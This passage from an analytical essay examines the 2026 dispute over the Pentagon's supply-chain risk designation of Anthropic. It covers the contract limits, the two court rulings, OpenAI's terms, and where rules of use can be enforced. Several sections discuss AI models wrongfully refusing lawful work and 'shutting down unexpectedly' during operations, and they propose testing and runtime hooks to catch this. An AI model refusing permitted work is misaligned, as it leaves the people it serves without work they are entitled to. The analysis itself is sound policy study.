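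Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, states the department's position more carefully than its own officials did. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier taking on critical work while keeping control over lawful military uses, because the department then can't be certain what the system will do. That is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but a weaker one for stopping the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

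### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He gave separate reasons for the two limits.

Anthropic's reason for limiting Claude's use in autonomous weapons was that the model was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could kill people. Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer does know things about its model that a buyer doesn't. But the reliability concern should stop applying as models improve, and a contract could state which test result would lift the limit. The department could then submit evidence from the kind of weapons review that Directive 3000.09 requires.

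On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI changes what a government can do to its own citizens "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, software could combine records that are each lawful to hold into a detailed picture of millions of people. Testing the model would not settle whether that is acceptable. The department's best reply is that Congress should close gaps in the law, and that a company has no authority to close them by contract. Anthropic can answer that it need not sell its product for a use it opposes while Congress decides.

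"All lawful uses" also covers more than the uses permitted today, since the department can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. A supplier that accepts the phrase therefore agrees in advance to uses that a later secretary may permit.

### Where a rule of use can sit

A rule such as "no autonomous weapons" can be a term of the contract, a habit that the supplier trains into the model or a filter that it adds, or a check in the customer's own software. The table shows how each worked for Claude in the department's systems:

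| Place | Who can change it | Who can see it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Both parties, by agreement | Both parties | Nothing while the model is running |
| Training | Anthropic, by training a new version | Nobody can read it directly, but the department can test for it | Any request that the model has learned to refuse |
| Supplier's filter | Anthropic, for the commercial Claude | Anthropic can't see the risk scores that Claude Gov's filter records | Some harmful requests to the commercial Claude, and nothing on Claude Gov |
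| Customer's software | The department or its contractor | The department or its contractor | Any tool call that passes through it |

Lin found that Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them, and it couldn't see the department's prompts. If the department had broken the limits, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a contractor or a newspaper. A contractual rule can't stop a model in the middle of an operation, so the limits couldn't have caused the failure the department feared.

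In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude or alter it during an operation. The undisputed evidence was that Anthropic could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and that the model does not change by itself. A week after the declaration, Michael warned only about updates. The government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate an installed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The remaining danger is that training could make the next version refuse a task that the last one performed.

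A supplier can promise to allow "all lawful uses" and still train a model that refuses lawful work, by accident or on purpose. The government's lawyers admitted to Lin that the department worried about secret changes to the model "regardless of" the department's contractual rights, and she concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by making that promise.

Testing addresses this danger better than a contract does. The department and its cloud providers already test each new version of Claude before approving it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. As in the depot's supervised trial, 2,995 test prompts without a wrongful refusal would be good evidence that the rate of wrongful refusals is below one in 1,000, and prompts are much easier to produce than releases. But if only one prompt in 10,000 triggers a wrongful refusal, a test of 2,995 random prompts would fail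 to find one about three times in four. The department would also need prompts that copy its rarest and most dangerous operations, and it should keep the old version installed until the new one has passed.

The department controls the rule completely only in its own software. A hook there that holds each tool call could refuse any order to fire unless an operator had approved the target. Anthropic could neither see nor change the hook, so it could never surprise a commander by altering the rule. But the hook would give Anthropic little assurance, because the department could remove it without telling anyone. The undisclosed limits on Agent Designer's agents have the same weakness. As a compromise, the contract could require the hook and have an inspector with the right clearance regularly confirm that it is still running.

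### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be the source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
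| Did the department punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, 2–1 for the department |

Lin blocked the first designation, the orders that federal agencies issued under Trump's ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government conceded that Hegseth's order had no basis in the statute. Lin found the official justification for the designation thin. It was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time, although the department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, such as not renewing the contract. Michael sent his email about being "very close" a day after the designation. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it.

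The appeals court had been more cautious from the start. In April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against interference with how the department obtains AI during a war.

In September Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The law therefore applied to Anthropic, which trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The question, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas was not persuaded by Anthropic's point that it has no remote switch, because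 the department can't use models "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic will have trained. He also mentioned the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The rulings on the two laws can both be right, since only one of the laws requires an adversary. The findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin's finding is convincing for the announcements of 27 February, because Hegseth's post attacked the company's "rhetoric" and forbade contractors any dealings with it, even ones unrelated to defence. It is less certain for the narrower exclusion from the department's own work, which Anthropic's refusal of a contract term could explain by itself, as Katsas held. But the department kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed,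 which suggests that it didn't expect the model to fail at any moment.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and thought it required deception, which nobody had shown. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced it would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is persuasive because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's reading the secretary could find the same kind of risk in any of them.

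The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on department work. It does not affect other federal agencies, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Contractors do not have to act until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

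On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The ruling could reach every company that sells the department a language model, so that argument is hard to accept. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands for now.

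### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. On 8 July it published the limits in its contracts, which rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems", or for high-stakes automated decisions (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

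On paper, OpenAI's limits cover both of Anthropic's subjects and add a third. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. If OpenAI's limits bind the department even where the law allows a use, the department has accepted from OpenAI what it punished Anthropic for requesting. If they only repeat what law and department policy already forbid, OpenAI has no veto, but its limits will loosen whenever the policy does. The published wording doesn't settle which is true, because it doesn't specify who decides whether a particular drone counts as an autonomous weapon.

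The wording may also matter, because a model that chooses targets for a person to approve doesn't "direct" a weapon. Anthropic's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", doesn't obviously cover such a model either, so the two companies might set the same limit.

The public positions of OpenAI and Anthropic are closer than the dispute suggests. In July, OpenAI described its role as helping to inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone". In March its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that they don't "get to weigh in" on whether a particular strike was good, according to a CNBC report quoted by Techdirt. Amodei had also disclaimed any say over particular operations.

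Amodei harshly criticized OpenAI's deal in a memo to his staff that leaked in March, calling the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He runs a rival company that had just lost the business, so his opinion needs independent support. But such a layer is awkward for the department, because it would have to be able to block requests to offer much protection against misuse, and it could then interrupt an operation in a way that Anthropic's contract terms never could.

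### Fifteen business days

New US procurement clauses from October 2026 add a contractual check on output a model has already produced. When the customer sends a notice of noncompliant output, the supplier has 15 business days to answer. This resembles a post-action check, except that a person at the supplier has to respond.

Three weeks is a reasonable time for a supplier to find out why a model refused a lawful request or invented a fact in a report, but it is far too long when an agent is taking actions. If the depot's agent releases ten shipments a day and the depot sends a notice about one of them, another 150 could leave before the supplier has to reply. The depot would have to cut off the agent's access to the release tool on the first day, and only the depot's own runtime can do that.

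The supplier may also know less about the fault than the customer does. Anthropic can't see the prompts that the department sends to Claude Gov, so a notice is useful only if it includes the prompt, the output, the tool calls and the model's version number. On a classified system, the supplier's investigator would need clearance to read them. Even if the supplier agrees with the complaint, it can't patch the installed model and has to train a replacement, which the department must then test again for new refusals.
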